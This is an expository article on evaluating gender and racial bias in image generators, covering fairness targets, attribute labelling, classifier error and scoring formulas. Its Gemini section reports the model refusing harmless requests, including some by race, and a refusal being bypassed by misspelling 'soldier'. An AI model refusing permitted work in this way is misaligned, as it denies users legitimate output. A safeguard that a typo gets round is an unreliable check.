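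A set of ten pictures of chief executives could be judged against the real proportion of women in the job or against equality. Women run about 10 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, according to *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026). A set with one woman matches that figure but falls 40 percentage points short of equality. A set with five women achieves equality but exceeds the real figure by 40 points, and a set with three misses both targets by 20 points.

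A generator that exaggerates a real imbalance misses both targets. If it draws no women as chief executives, it has too few by either standard, and the two standards give different results only once the share of women reaches 10 per cent. Much of the published evidence concerns exaggerations of this kind, which may be why so many papers do not defend their choice of target.

Equal performance is compatible with either of the other two, since it does not specify how often each group should appear. Richter and colleagues also discuss substantive equality, which means deliberately showing an under-represented group more often than it occurs in reality. Their example is a request for ten chief executives that returns ten women. Researchers have suggested doing this temporarily, for instance in advertisements, but it is rare as a standard for testing.

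### Which real world?

Naik and Nushi tested how closely pictures from two generators matched the American workforce. For each occupation, they took the first 50 pictures of people from DALL-E 2 and from an early Stable Diffusion, and paid three crowdworkers to label each picture. They compared the results with 2022 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The share of women in the pictures came within 5 percentage points of the official figure in 8 of 43 occupations for DALL-E 2 and in 7 for Stable Diffusion.

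With only fifty pictures per occupation, a generator whose underlying shares matched the workforce exactly would still miss the 5-point band by chance about half the time for an evenly split occupation, and less often for a lopsided one. It should therefore land inside the band for more than 20 of the 43 occupations, so chance can't explain a result of 8.

Both generators mostly drew more women in occupations that employ more women. The correlation between women's share of the pictures and their share of the workforce was 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. But both often exaggerated the imbalance. DALL-E 2 drew almost no women as chief executives or computer programmers, and Stable Diffusion drew almost no men as nurses or housekeepers.

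Naik and Nushi warn that matching the workforce figures would not prove a generator fair, since the workforce has its own biases. It would only show that the generator wasn't making them worse. Their figures also cover only one country in one year. If women make up 40 per cent of doctors in one country and 70 per cent in another, a generator that shows women as 40 per cent of doctors everywhere matches the first country but is 30 points too low for the second. A prompt can also name a period, and doctors in 1950 need different figures from doctors today.

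When a prompt names a place, the evaluator knows which country's figures to look up. Most prompts don't name one, and the generators then lean towards particular countries. Naik and Nushi generated pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library or breakfast, first without naming a country and then naming each of twelve, and compared the pictures using CLIP. The default pictures were closest to those for the United States, Germany and Australia, and among the furthest from those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea. Someone has to decide whether pictures from prompts that name no place should be compared with figures for the user's country, the developer's country or the whole world.

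Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user decide what counts as fair. Their tool takes a prompt such as "a doctor" and a chosen scope, such as the United States or the world, and queries a language model for the relevant statistics, with sources and a confidence estimate. The tool then splits the request into more specific prompts in those proportions. In their illustration for "doctor", the language model returned 55.2 per cent White, 19.7 per cent Asian, 5.8 per cent Black and 19.3 per cent other.

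Many prompts, such as "a smiling person", have no official statistics to compare against, so the tool defaults to equal shares of six skin types. Even where statistics exist, they may not fit the measurement. Labour statistics count people by race, while Nizam and Davis measure skin tone in the pictures, because they think race can't be read reliably from a face. Neither measure can be converted into the other, so for occupations Nizam and Davis report only whether skin tones moved in the expected direction, not how far the pictures were from the target.

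### Four hard prompts

In AlDahoul and colleagues' study, 99.3 per cent of the nurses SDXL generated were women. Most American nurses are women, but the share is lower than that. The images would need to include more men to match the workforce, and more still to show men and women equally.

The chief executive is a harder case, because the real share of women depends on whom one counts. The Fortune 500 covers only very large companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also counts the heads of much smaller organisations, and its share of women is considerably higher. Hospital executives are a different population again. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* collected 400 pictures of hospital executives from each of three generators. Men made up 86.5 per cent of the pictures from DALL-E, 69.5 per cent from Midjourney and 50.3 per cent from Google's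 Imagen. Imagen almost exactly meets a standard of equal shares. Whether it also matches real hospitals depends on who holds these jobs, and on whether one averages over chief executives and chief nurses or checks each job separately.

Equal shares works only where every group could plausibly appear, so it doesn't make sense for prompts such as a German soldier in 1943 or a medieval pope. Every medieval pope was a man, so even a single picture of a woman in that role is false. Some chief executives are women, so a picture of one is accurate, and only a whole set of pictures can mislead anyone about how many there are. This seems to be the main difference between the historical prompts and the modern ones. Matching the real world works for both.

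### Gemini in February 2024

Google's image generator provided a public example of this difference. In early February 2024, Google added image generation, based on its Imagen 2 model, to the chatbot it was about to rename Gemini. Within three weeks, users were sharing generated pictures of Black and Asian people in German Second World War uniforms, female popes, and American founding fathers who were not White.

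The *New York Times* reported that Gemini at first refused one user's request for a picture of a German soldier in 1943, then complied when the user misspelled "soldier". It also reported that Gemini drew Chinese and Black couples on request but declined to draw White ones. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, published the company's explanation the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users all over the world who asked for football players or someone walking a dog would not want to see only one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that the tuning had not allowed for prompts that clearly should not show a range, and that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless requests. A few days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai,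 told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable". Google began restoring pictures of people in late August, with a newer model, Imagen 3. The case was later used to argue for American rules on "unbiased" AI.

A score that rewards an even mix would have rated the diverse German soldiers above accurate ones. It would not have counted the refusals, because they produced no pictures. The soldiers were inaccurate, and Richter and colleagues also call them morally repellent, because the pictures put members of persecuted minorities in the uniform of the regime that killed them.

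Raghavan's explanation includes a rough rule that generic prompts should produce a range of people, and prompts that specify a person or a historical setting should produce accurate images. The rule is sensible and would have prevented the images of the soldiers, but it doesn't define how wide the range should be when a prompt asks for a chief executive.

Google's technical report on the newer model, *Imagen 3* (2024), is similarly cautious. It measures the spread of perceived age, gender and skin tone for generic prompts about people, and reports the percentage of prompts for which every picture fell into a single category. The second measure is a very weak target, since a set of 99 men and one woman would pass. Its advantage is that hardly anyone would defend the results it flags, provided that the test prompts leave out groups whose members really do all fall into one category, such as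 popes.

### Does a head count measure stereotyping?

A measurement has construct validity if it captures the concept it is named for. The idea comes from psychological testing, where an anxiety questionnaire should identify anxious people and not, say, slow readers. Papers on image generators often count men and women and present the result as evidence about stereotypes, but such a count may not measure stereotyping.

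Counting the men and women in a set of images misses a good deal. Wu and colleagues distinguish two directions of gender bias. In one, a neutral prompt produces more of one gender. In the other, naming a gender changes the rest of the picture, including clothes, objects and background. They cite studies in which generators tended to put women in skirts and men in suits. A set with fifty men in suits and fifty women in skirts is balanced by head count but still shows the second bias. Luna and colleagues give another example, in which a request for a female teacher who isn't smiling still produces a smiling one.

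AlDahoul and colleagues found something similar with race. They generated 1,000 faces for each of six racial groups and measured how closely the faces in each group resembled one another. White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least. The Middle Eastern men in a small sample all had beards and brown skin. If such men made up exactly one sixth of a set, counting the faces by race would not reveal how alike they were.

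To deal with these problems, AlDahoul and colleagues built two separate models. The first evened out the shares of each group. They trained the second further on varied photographs, and it lowered the average similarity of Middle Eastern faces from 0.61 to 0.41, where 1 means identical. Counting the people in each group does not capture stereotyping, so the first model alone may not have been enough.

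Some stereotypes are about places rather than people's faces. When Naik and Nushi asked for "an office in Ethiopia", both generators drew a much poorer place than photographs from search engines showed.

A head count can also raise a false alarm, as it would for images of the popes. It is a valid measure of who appears, but it can mislead when evaluators use it as a proxy for stereotyping or harm.

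### What the pictures do to viewers

One way to defend the head count would be to show that it predicts harm. If skewed images give people false beliefs about who does a job, the skew is worth measuring, even though a head count misses differences in clothing, such as skirts and suits.

AlDahoul and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments on this with American participants. In each one, people looked at six generated pictures, answered questions about every picture, and then estimated a percentage. In the gender experiment, the pictures showed accountants, mathematicians or tailors, and participants estimated what share of people in that occupation in the United States are men. Some participants saw six men and others saw three men and three women. The other three experiments covered the share of White people in three other occupations, the share of Middle Eastern men who have beards,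 and the share of Middle Eastern women who wear head coverings. For each question, another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

Compared with those people, participants who saw the varied pictures gave lower estimates in all four experiments. The uniform pictures raised the estimates in three experiments and had no significant effect in the fourth, which was on race and occupation. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI rather than an artist made no significant difference, which suggests that labels may not protect viewers.

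These effects appeared in answers that participants gave moments after looking at the images. Participants had also just noted each person's gender, race or facial hair, which would have drawn their attention to the feature in question. AlDahoul and colleagues count a lower estimate as less bias, but a lower estimate is more accurate only if people had started too high.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, used a more natural task, though with search results instead of generated pictures. They recruited 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. Some participants looked up 22 occupations each on Google Images, others looked up written descriptions of 22 occupations each on Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for female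 to 1 for male.

The image group's associations were on average 0.06 stronger than those of either other group, on a scale where the strongest possible association is 1. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as the job of model, which people rated −0.32 after reading about models and −0.62 after seeing pictures. The text group did not differ from the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues also tested unconscious associations, but they treat those results as only suggestive, and the difference between images and text was not statistically significant.

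There is some evidence on choices as well as beliefs. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* covers five experiments with 2,994 American adults. When choosing pictures, people made biased choices less often if fewer of the options were stereotypical.

The experiments give the head count some support, because who appears in a set of pictures seems to shift what viewers say about the world, at least briefly. But the experiments offer little help in setting a limit. AlDahoul and colleagues compared six men out of six with three out of six, while a regulator would want to know whether 60 per cent men has a different effect from 70 per cent.

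Experiments on how images affect viewers don't settle the choice of target. If pictures of pilots with equal numbers of men and women led viewers to believe that half of all pilots are women, someone who worries about false beliefs would count that as a harm and prefer pictures that match the real share of women, while someone who worries that girls don't picture themselves as pilots might welcome it. The same experimental result would support a different fairness score for each of them.

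### Could one target serve everywhere?

The case for a universal target is partly practical. Scores are comparable only if everyone measures distance from the same target, and equal shares is the easiest one to agree on. It needs no statistics, works for prompts like "a smiling person", and doesn't reproduce past hiring discrimination in the images. Supporters of real-world shares can answer that their target is truthful and would have spared Google its controversy.

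A fair mix may also be the one users want. Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, to estimate the share of men or women in six categories: chief executives, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists. They mixed in nine unrelated questions to hide the study's purpose. Each participant then looked at eleven AI-generated pictures, each showing ten people from one category, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and said which mix was appropriate.

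On average, participants preferred a gender mix close to what they believed the real one to be. This held for both women and men, and for people with low and high scores on a sexism scale. Only 5 per cent of participants believed the real shares were unequal and still chose an even split. For chief executives, nurses and terrorists, participants preferred a mix somewhat closer to equal than the one they believed was real. But 14 per cent wanted to see only the dominant gender, perhaps because they wanted a typical example rather than a sample of the population.

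*Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) adds a smaller piece of evidence for the same conclusion. It found that users often thought stereotypical pictures were closer to what they had expected.

Richter and colleagues stress that preferences can't settle what is ethical, and they tested only gender, in one country. Their participants also wanted pictures to match the world as they believed it to be. On average, participants estimated that 80 per cent of chief executives were men, well below the Fortune 500 figure, and experiments such as those by Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that pictures help to form such beliefs. If generators followed users' expectations and users took their expectations from pictures, the pictures could keep reinforcing a false belief.

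Averages can also hide the views of the people with the most reason to complain. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" were far from what participants expected. Participants with marginalised identities in particular saw incorrect and often dehumanising stereotypes of themselves. This doesn't contradict Richter and colleagues, who asked about proportions. People can want realistic proportions in pictures of nurses and still object to how those pictures portray people.

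Smith and colleagues reject both equal shares and real-world shares as universal ideals. They found that most papers adopt a target without defending it, and they want authors to explain why they chose it and what its drawbacks are. Nizam and Davis likewise argue for declaring the target in advance and checking the pictures against it.

Declaring a target makes the value judgement visible, which is better than hiding it in a formula. But a developer whose generator draws 90 per cent men could declare 90 per cent as the target and report an error of zero. Nizam and Davis accept that their method does not prevent biased targets, so somebody other than the developer would have to approve the target.

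Such a body could begin without a complete theory of fairness. It could reject SDXL's nurses, 99.3 per cent of whom are women, under either share target, and it could reject a filter that blocks pictures of people with bipolar disorder without using a share target at all. It would have to choose between the targets for cases like Imagen's hospital executives, 50.3 per cent of whom are men.

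## How the people in generated images are labelled

A generated person, unlike a person in a photograph, has no gender or ethnicity to state, so an attribute label can only record how the figure looks. Every count of who appears in a set of images depends on these labels, and different ways of labelling can give different counts for the same images.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, used several programs to label 3,200 pictures of people at work generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their scores imply a gender split of about 51 to 49 with CLIP's labels and about 59 to 41 with labels from FairFace, a face classifier. FairFace found no face in 4 per cent of the pictures, too few to explain the gap. Differences like this may partly explain why Bakr's team and Lee and colleagues disagreed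 about DALL-E 2.

### Four ways to assign a label

Luna and colleagues catalogued 38 ways to evaluate gender bias in generated images, and 28 of them begin by predicting the gender of the people shown. Seven of the 28 use CLIP, eight use a model that answers questions about images or writes captions, eleven use some other classifier, and two use human annotators.

A face classifier finds a face, crops the picture to it and gives a probability for each category, such as each race or gender. The FairFace classifier, trained on the photo dataset of the same name, uses seven racial categories and two genders. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in image generators, does not use such classifiers because they often confuse the main figure with people in the background.

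CLIP can classify images without further training. The evaluator compares the image with texts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" and uses the closer one as the label. The comparison uses the whole image, so clothes and surroundings can affect the label as well as the face. Since CLIP associates doctors with men, a white coat might lead it to label an ambiguous figure "male".

CLIP is a vision-language model that can only compare images with text. Other vision-language models can write answers to direct questions. Onoda and colleagues asked one of them, Qwen2.5-VL, whether the person in an image appeared White, then whether they appeared Black, and so on through five categories. They kept the category with the strongest "yes".

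Human annotators choose from the same kind of list, and evaluators usually treat the annotators' labels as the standard for judging the software. But labelling by hand is slow. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a debiasing method, estimated that labelling all its test images by hand would require about 20,000 judgements from each annotator.

For *BiasIG*, ten annotators labelled 1,000 generated images. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model's labels matched the annotators'. All the models except CLIP can write answers to questions.

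| Model | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2 | 71.4 | 37.9 |
| BLIP-2 | 97.4 | 77.1 | 69.6 |
| MiniCPM-V-2 | 98.2 | 88.5 | 32.4 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5 | 100.0 | 78.9 | 61.5 |
| InternVL | 100.0 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| InternVL, trained further on FairFace photographs | 100.0 | 98.6 | 95.2 |

A model that labels one attribute well may label another badly. Of the unmodified models, MiniCPM-V-2 was the best at labelling race and the worst at labelling age. Further training on 195,028 photographs fixed most of InternVL's errors. The retrained model is the benchmark's own labelling model, though, and other teams would have to repeat the accuracy check on their own images.

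Automatic age labels were also a problem in *ContextBias* (2026). Annotators looked at ten images at a time, named the most common age range and moved a slider to show how many images fitted it. The automatic labels agreed with the annotators in every case for SDXL but in only 65 per cent of cases for another generator, FLUX.1.

Agreement also falls for attributes that are harder to see. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) compared people's ratings with those of two vision-language models. The correlation was 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age together, but for the remaining categories it was 0.51 for one model and 0.60 for the other.

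### Why race is harder than gender

Gaintseva and colleagues had two annotators from their own laboratory label 600 images by gender, race or the presence of eyeglasses. The images came from two generators, SDXL and SANA, with and without debiasing, and the annotators did not know which were which. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.98 or higher for gender and eyeglasses, but only 0.71 for race on SDXL and 0.73 on SANA. The annotators disagreed on the race of about one person in five.

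The researchers then checked whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could replace the annotators. Its race labels matched one annotator's about 95 per cent of the time and the other's 83 to 86 per cent of the time, at least as often as the two annotators' labels matched each other. CLIP's labels matched the annotators' only about half the time.

CLIP's errors on race were mostly failures to recognise White figures, which it often labelled Latino or Asian. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, it recognised 26 per cent of the White figures from SDXL and 5 per cent of those from SANA. Most of the figures that the unmodified generators drew were White, so CLIP's labels made the output look more varied than it was. Debiasing SDXL reduced the average distance from equal shares by 35 per cent when measured with CLIP's labels (from 0.145 to 0.095), and by 65 per cent when measured with GPT-4o's (from 0.243 to 0.085).

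Gaintseva and colleagues conclude that CLIP understates their method's improvement. This is true in nine of their ten comparisons, but in the tenth, on age in SANA, the improvement was slightly larger when measured with CLIP than with GPT-4o. An evaluator can't assume that CLIP will understate an improvement, because the direction of the error depends on which groups the classifier confuses and how often the generator produces images of them.

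CLIP also often mislabelled White faces in real photographs. Onoda and colleagues tested it on 2,500 photographs from the FairFace collection, 500 for each of five groups, and it labelled 212 of the 500 White people as Latino. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy in each group, was 0.767. The FairFace classifier scored 0.805 on photographs from its own collection, excluding those in which the software found no face. Counting those as errors lowers its score to 0.755, slightly below CLIP's.

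The labels diverged further on generated images. Onoda and colleagues scored the racial mix of the unmodified generator's images on a scale where 1 means equal shares. The score was 0.423 with CLIP's labels, 0.286 with Qwen2.5-VL's and 0.494 with FairFace's. Agreement between pairs of programs, measured by kappa, was only 0.37 to 0.45. With all three sets of labels, however, the paper's training method made the mix more even, raising the score by between 0.24 and 0.36. Labels too unreliable for an absolute score may therefore still show a large improvement.

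*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports much better results. Its test images came from prompts that named the race and gender of everyone in the picture, and these served as the correct labels. FairFace and CLIP matched them 95 to 96 per cent of the time on race and over 99 per cent on gender. DeepFace, another face-analysis program, matched them 88 per cent of the time on race and 93 per cent on gender.

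Agreement is probably lower for neutral prompts because they can produce a figure whom people would classify differently, while a generator asked for a Black woman draws someone who clearly fits the description. Bias tests mostly use neutral prompts, so the lower agreement found by Onoda and colleagues is probably more representative of those tests.

### How classifier error changes a count

A fairly accurate classifier can still give a misleading count. Suppose it recognises 97 per cent of men and 85 per cent of women, and a set contains 50 of each. On average, it labels 42.5 of the women and 1.5 of the men as women, so the balanced set appears to contain 44 per cent women.

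If $p$ is the true share of women, $a_w$ the share of women the classifier recognises and $a_m$ the share of men it recognises, the measured share is

$$\hat{p} = p\,a_w + (1-p)(1-a_m)$$

The first term counts the women it labels correctly and the second counts the men it mistakes for women. Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - (1-a_m)}{a_w - (1-a_m)} = \frac{0.44 - 0.03}{0.85 - 0.03} = 0.5$$

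This classifier can also overcount women. If women make up 10 per cent of the set, it labels 11.2 per cent of the people as women, because there are so many men that more men are mislabelled as women than women as men. The two errors cancel when women make up about 17 per cent of the set.

The point about classifier error comes from *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023), which tested the assumption in earlier work that an accurate classifier gives an accurate count. Teo and colleagues paid crowdworkers to label about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and collected about 2,000 labelled images from Stable Diffusion. They compared the classifiers' counts with the human ones.

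Human labellers classed 64.2 per cent of StyleGAN2's faces as women. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97 per cent estimated the share at 61.0 per cent, which is 5 per cent too low in relative terms. A weaker classifier, which recognised 80 per cent of women and 92 per cent of men, estimated it at 53.2 per cent, close to an even split.

Their correction method, CLEAM, applies the formula above to the average of many batches and adds a confidence interval. It brought the two estimates to 63.8 and 63.6 per cent, and cut the better classifier's relative error from 4.98 to 0.62 per cent. Teo and colleagues also note that three earlier debiasing papers had reported relative improvements of 2.35, 0.75 and 0.32 per cent, all smaller than the measurement error they had found.

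The correction depends on knowing the classifier's error rates for the images being labelled. Teo and colleagues measured their classifier's error rates on real photographs and found that they carried over well to generated faces, but that won't always happen. CLIP correctly labelled 52 per cent of White people in Onoda and colleagues' photographs, but 26 and 5 per cent of the White figures in the *EquiSteer* images. The two teams worded CLIP's category descriptions differently, which may explain some of the drop, but an evaluator who used the 52 per cent figure to correct the *EquiSteer* count would get a wrong answer.

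In the worked example, suppose the classifier recognises only 75 per cent of generated women, but the evaluator still assumes 85 per cent. The balanced set then appears to contain 39 per cent women, and the correction raises this only to 44 per cent. The same error can occur within a single test if the classifier misses more women among mechanics than among nurses and the evaluator uses one average rate for both.

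With small samples, the formula can also give a negative share. If a generator draws 50 men and the classifier labels all of them correctly, the corrected share of women is −3.7 per cent. The correction also magnifies random variation, by about a fifth in this example and by much more with a poor classifier. If a classifier recognises 50 per cent of women and 55 per cent of men, the denominator is 0.05, so a one-point change in the measured share moves the corrected share by 20 points.

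Teo and colleagues covered only attributes with two values. With five racial groups, the evaluator has to estimate how often the classifier gives each of the five labels to members of each group, which makes 25 rates. The formula also assumes that every person in a generated image has a correct label. If two careful annotators disagree about a person's race, there may be no error rate to measure.

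Label error matters much less when the skew is large. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 images, and it labelled 76.4 per cent of them as men. If the true split were even and DeepFace labelled 97 per cent of the men correctly, it would have to mistake 56 per cent of the women for men to produce that figure. One of the paper's authors checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 86 per cent, but that much error still could not produce the skew.

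*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) makes the same argument about race. In its tests, 23 to 81 per cent of the faces, depending on the generator, would have needed a different race label to match the reference population. Label error matters more when the gap is small, such as a measured share of 44 per cent against a target of 50.

### Skin-tone scales

Some evaluators label skin tone instead of race, since a computer seems able to measure colour. The Fitzpatrick scale sorts skin into six types. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to predict how patients' skin would react to sunlight, based on how easily they burned and tanned. Generated figures don't burn or tan, so evaluators have to match a figure's colour to a type, which the scale was not designed for. Fitzpatrick's original version covered only white skin, and the two darkest types came later.

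The Monk scale has ten tones and covers dark skin in more detail. The sociologist Ellis Monk developed it, and Google published it in 2022. A common way to apply it is to find the skin pixels in a picture, average their colour and choose the nearest tone. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *INFELM* that the tones are unevenly spaced and that tones 5 and 6 are the nearest match for most of the colour range, so faces that look quite different can all be labelled tone 6. Lee and colleagues used this method, so their favourable result for DALL-E 2 on skin tone deserves some caution.

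Lighting and artistic style also change the pixels. A face in a dim room is darker than the same face in daylight, and a painted portrait may have no realistic skin colour at all. People try to allow for this in different ways, and Jin and colleagues say that practitioners accept an error of one step in either direction. An error of one step can still change a figure's label. *INFELM* merges the ten tones into five groups, so a figure rated tone 5 instead of tone 4 is labelled "tan" instead of "yellow".

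To improve accuracy, Jin and colleagues built a classifier that uses the shape of the face as well as its colour. They trained the part that handles shape on synthetic faces from six groups defined by geographic origin, and report a gain in precision of at least 16 per cent. However, two figures with the same skin colour could be given different skin-tone labels because one has, say, a more typically European face, so ethnicity would affect a measurement that was supposed to avoid it.

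Other researchers use only skin colour and try to measure it better. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) normalises and masks 3,200 images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 before measuring skin tone.

In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) record both race labels and skin colour, which they measure in CIELAB, a numerical colour system with no fixed steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the widest range of skin tones of the models they tested, but its racial mix was the furthest from census figures overall. A buyer who measured only skin tone might have picked it as the most representative.

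### Do the categories build in the prejudice?

Luna and colleagues raise the more basic objection that predicting gender from a face can reinforce fixed ideas of what men and women look like. A classifier with only two gender labels cannot label anyone as non-binary. A classifier that has learned to associate long hair with women may label a short-haired woman as a man, so a generator that draws women in varied ways could appear to draw too few women.

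Racial categories have the same problem. Onoda and colleagues used five, which they acknowledge leave out Middle Eastern, Indigenous and multiracial people, among others. FairFace does have a Middle Eastern category, so they dropped its probability and rescaled the rest. A depicted person whom FairFace rated 60 per cent Middle Eastern, 25 per cent White and 15 per cent Latino would become 62.5 per cent White and 37.5 per cent Latino. Their measure would therefore not penalise a generator for never drawing anyone Middle Eastern.

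The usual defence of these labels is that they describe appearance, not identity, and that viewers respond to appearance. *Newer Is Not Fairer* calls its gender labels a proxy for how people perceive a figure. The experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues support this, because the pictures shifted viewers' estimates even though the figures in them had no identity.

This seems a good reason to measure perceived categories, but it doesn't justify assigning every person in an image to a definite category. If viewers can't tell whether someone is a man or a woman, "unclear" is the accurate label. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) gave its four annotators an "ambiguous" option for gender, and they still agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race.

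Evaluators also need to report the unclear cases. Gaintseva and colleagues let GPT-4o answer "uncertain" and left those images out when they compared it with CLIP. That removed about a fifth of the images in the race test but at most about 4 per cent in the gender test. Leaving out unclear cases makes the labels look more reliable and may remove exactly the people who don't fit the categories.

What viewers perceive also depends on who they are. The ten annotators for *BiasIG* included Black, White, Latino, Chinese, Malaysian and Indian people, while *EquiSteer* relied on two people from one laboratory. Someone in Brazil and someone in Sweden may well put the same face in different racial categories, even if both accurately report what they see.

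The objection has more force when developers use labels to train a generator. The easiest way to score well with a classifier may be to generate people who look typical of their category, such as women with long hair. Onoda and colleagues trained a generator with CLIP's labels as the reward. When they raised one training setting from 5 to 13, the fairness score rose from 0.664 to 0.703 when measured with CLIP, but fell slightly when measured with FairFace or Qwen2.5-VL. The extra gain was apparently specific to CLIP. This is a reason to test a generator with a different labeller from the one used to train it, though it doesn't show that the people in the images became more stereotyped.

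### Measuring without labels

An evaluator can avoid assigning a category to each figure by using clustering software, which groups similar images without naming the groups. If pictures of doctors and nurses fall into almost entirely separate clusters, the two prompts produce different-looking results. But the difference might be gender, or it might be white coats and blue scrubs. Someone has to look at the clusters to find out, so the method still requires a person to label the clusters, though not each figure.

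Evaluators can also compare the images' embeddings from a network such as CLIP. For example, they generate pictures of "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor" and check which of the gendered sets the neutral set resembles more. Luna and colleagues note that such methods can pick up implicit stereotypes that gender labels miss. Comparing whole scenes can also capture details such as skirts and suits, which a count of men and women leaves out. However, the prompts still specify two genders, and any association the network has learned between men and doctors affects the result.

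An embedding comparison also doesn't normally give each group's share of the images, so nobody can check it against a target such as 40 per cent women. Teo and colleagues tested an exception called Diversity, which estimates the share from how similar the generated images are to a balanced set of real photographs. Its relative error was 9 to 14 per cent. Counting labels from a classifier built on the same type of network gave errors of 6 to 17 per cent, and the corrected count gave errors below 2 per cent. To use Diversity, someone also has to label the photographs in the balanced set.

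Open-ended bias detection does not need a fixed list of categories. In systems such as OpenBias and TIBET, a language model generates a list of possible biases from the prompt, such as in the age of a skateboarder or the state of a kitchen. A vision-language model then answers questions about the images. This can reveal biases that nobody thought to list, but the answers are still labels and have the same errors. The list also depends on the language model. If it includes gender and age for one generator's chefs but clothing for another's, the evaluator cannot compare the two generators on the same measure.

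## How labels become a score and a verdict

Once every figure in a test has an attribute label, the evaluator has counts, such as 65 men and 35 women for "a photo of a doctor". To reach a verdict, the evaluator also needs a formula that turns each prompt's counts into one number (a disparity statistic), a way to combine the numbers from different prompts, and a limit beyond which the generator fails. Two evaluators with identical labels can disagree about which generator is less biased if they use different formulas or combine the numbers differently.

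### Four formulas

In the formulas below, $p_k$ is the share of pictures that show group $k$, $t_k$ is the target share for that group under the fairness standard, and $K$ is the number of groups.

Fairness Discrepancy is the straight-line distance between the actual shares and the target:

$$\text{FD} = \sqrt{\sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2}$$

The score is 0 when the output meets the target. If the target is an even split, 65 men and 35 women are each 0.15 away from their target share, so the score is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21.

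Normalised entropy measures how evenly the pictures spread over the groups:

$$H = \frac{-\sum_k p_k \log p_k}{\log K}$$

Normalised entropy is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. A 65 to 35 split scores 0.93. Dividing by $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of groups, puts scores for two genders and five racial groups on the same scale. The formula always measures against equal shares, so it cannot use a different target. If a generator drew women as 10 per cent of chief executives, matching the Fortune 500, its normalised entropy would be only 0.47, but its Fairness Discrepancy from that real-world share would be 0, the best possible score.

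The other two statistics use only the most common and the least common group:

$$\text{gap} = \max_k p_k - \min_k p_k \qquad\qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{\min_k p_k}{\max_k p_k}$$

For the doctors, the gap is 0.30 and the ratio is 0.54.

The four-fifths rule sets a minimum of 0.8 for a ratio of this kind. It comes from 1978 American hiring guidelines and originally compared an employer's hiring rates for different groups. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which counts as evidence of discrimination. An image generator has no applicants, so evaluators who borrow the rule compare each group's share of the pictures. In effect, they assume that equal numbers of men and women applied, which makes equal shares the target here too.

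With two groups and an even split as the target, all four numbers depend only on how far the split is from 50 to 50, so they always rank two generators in the same order on a single prompt. Bakr's team and Lee and colleagues used different distances in their tests of DALL-E 2, but on any one prompt the same generator would have been the more skewed by either distance. The rankings can differ once an evaluator averages over prompts. Suppose one generator draws only men for one job and an even split for another, while a second draws 76 per cent men for both. The first has the better average gap (0.50 against 0.52), but the second has a much better average entropy (0.79 against 0.50).

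### Doctors and nurses

How an evaluator combines prompts can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose an evaluator generates the same number of pictures of doctors and nurses with each of two models. In model A's pictures, 90 per cent of the doctors and 10 per cent of the nurses are men, while in model B's, 65 per cent are men for both jobs. The evaluator can pool all of a model's pictures and compute each statistic once, or compute it separately for each job and average the results.

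| Statistic | Best value | A, pooled | B, pooled | A, by prompt | B, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Discrepancy | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Largest gap | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Model A is perfect on all four statistics when results are pooled across prompts, because its lack of female doctors offsets its lack of male nurses. But it is far worse than model B on all four when each prompt is scored separately.

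Pooling correctly shows that women appear less often in B's output as a whole, which may matter to somebody worried about the overall visibility of women. But for a user who asks model A for pictures of doctors, the women in its pictures of nurses don't make up for an imbalance among the doctors.

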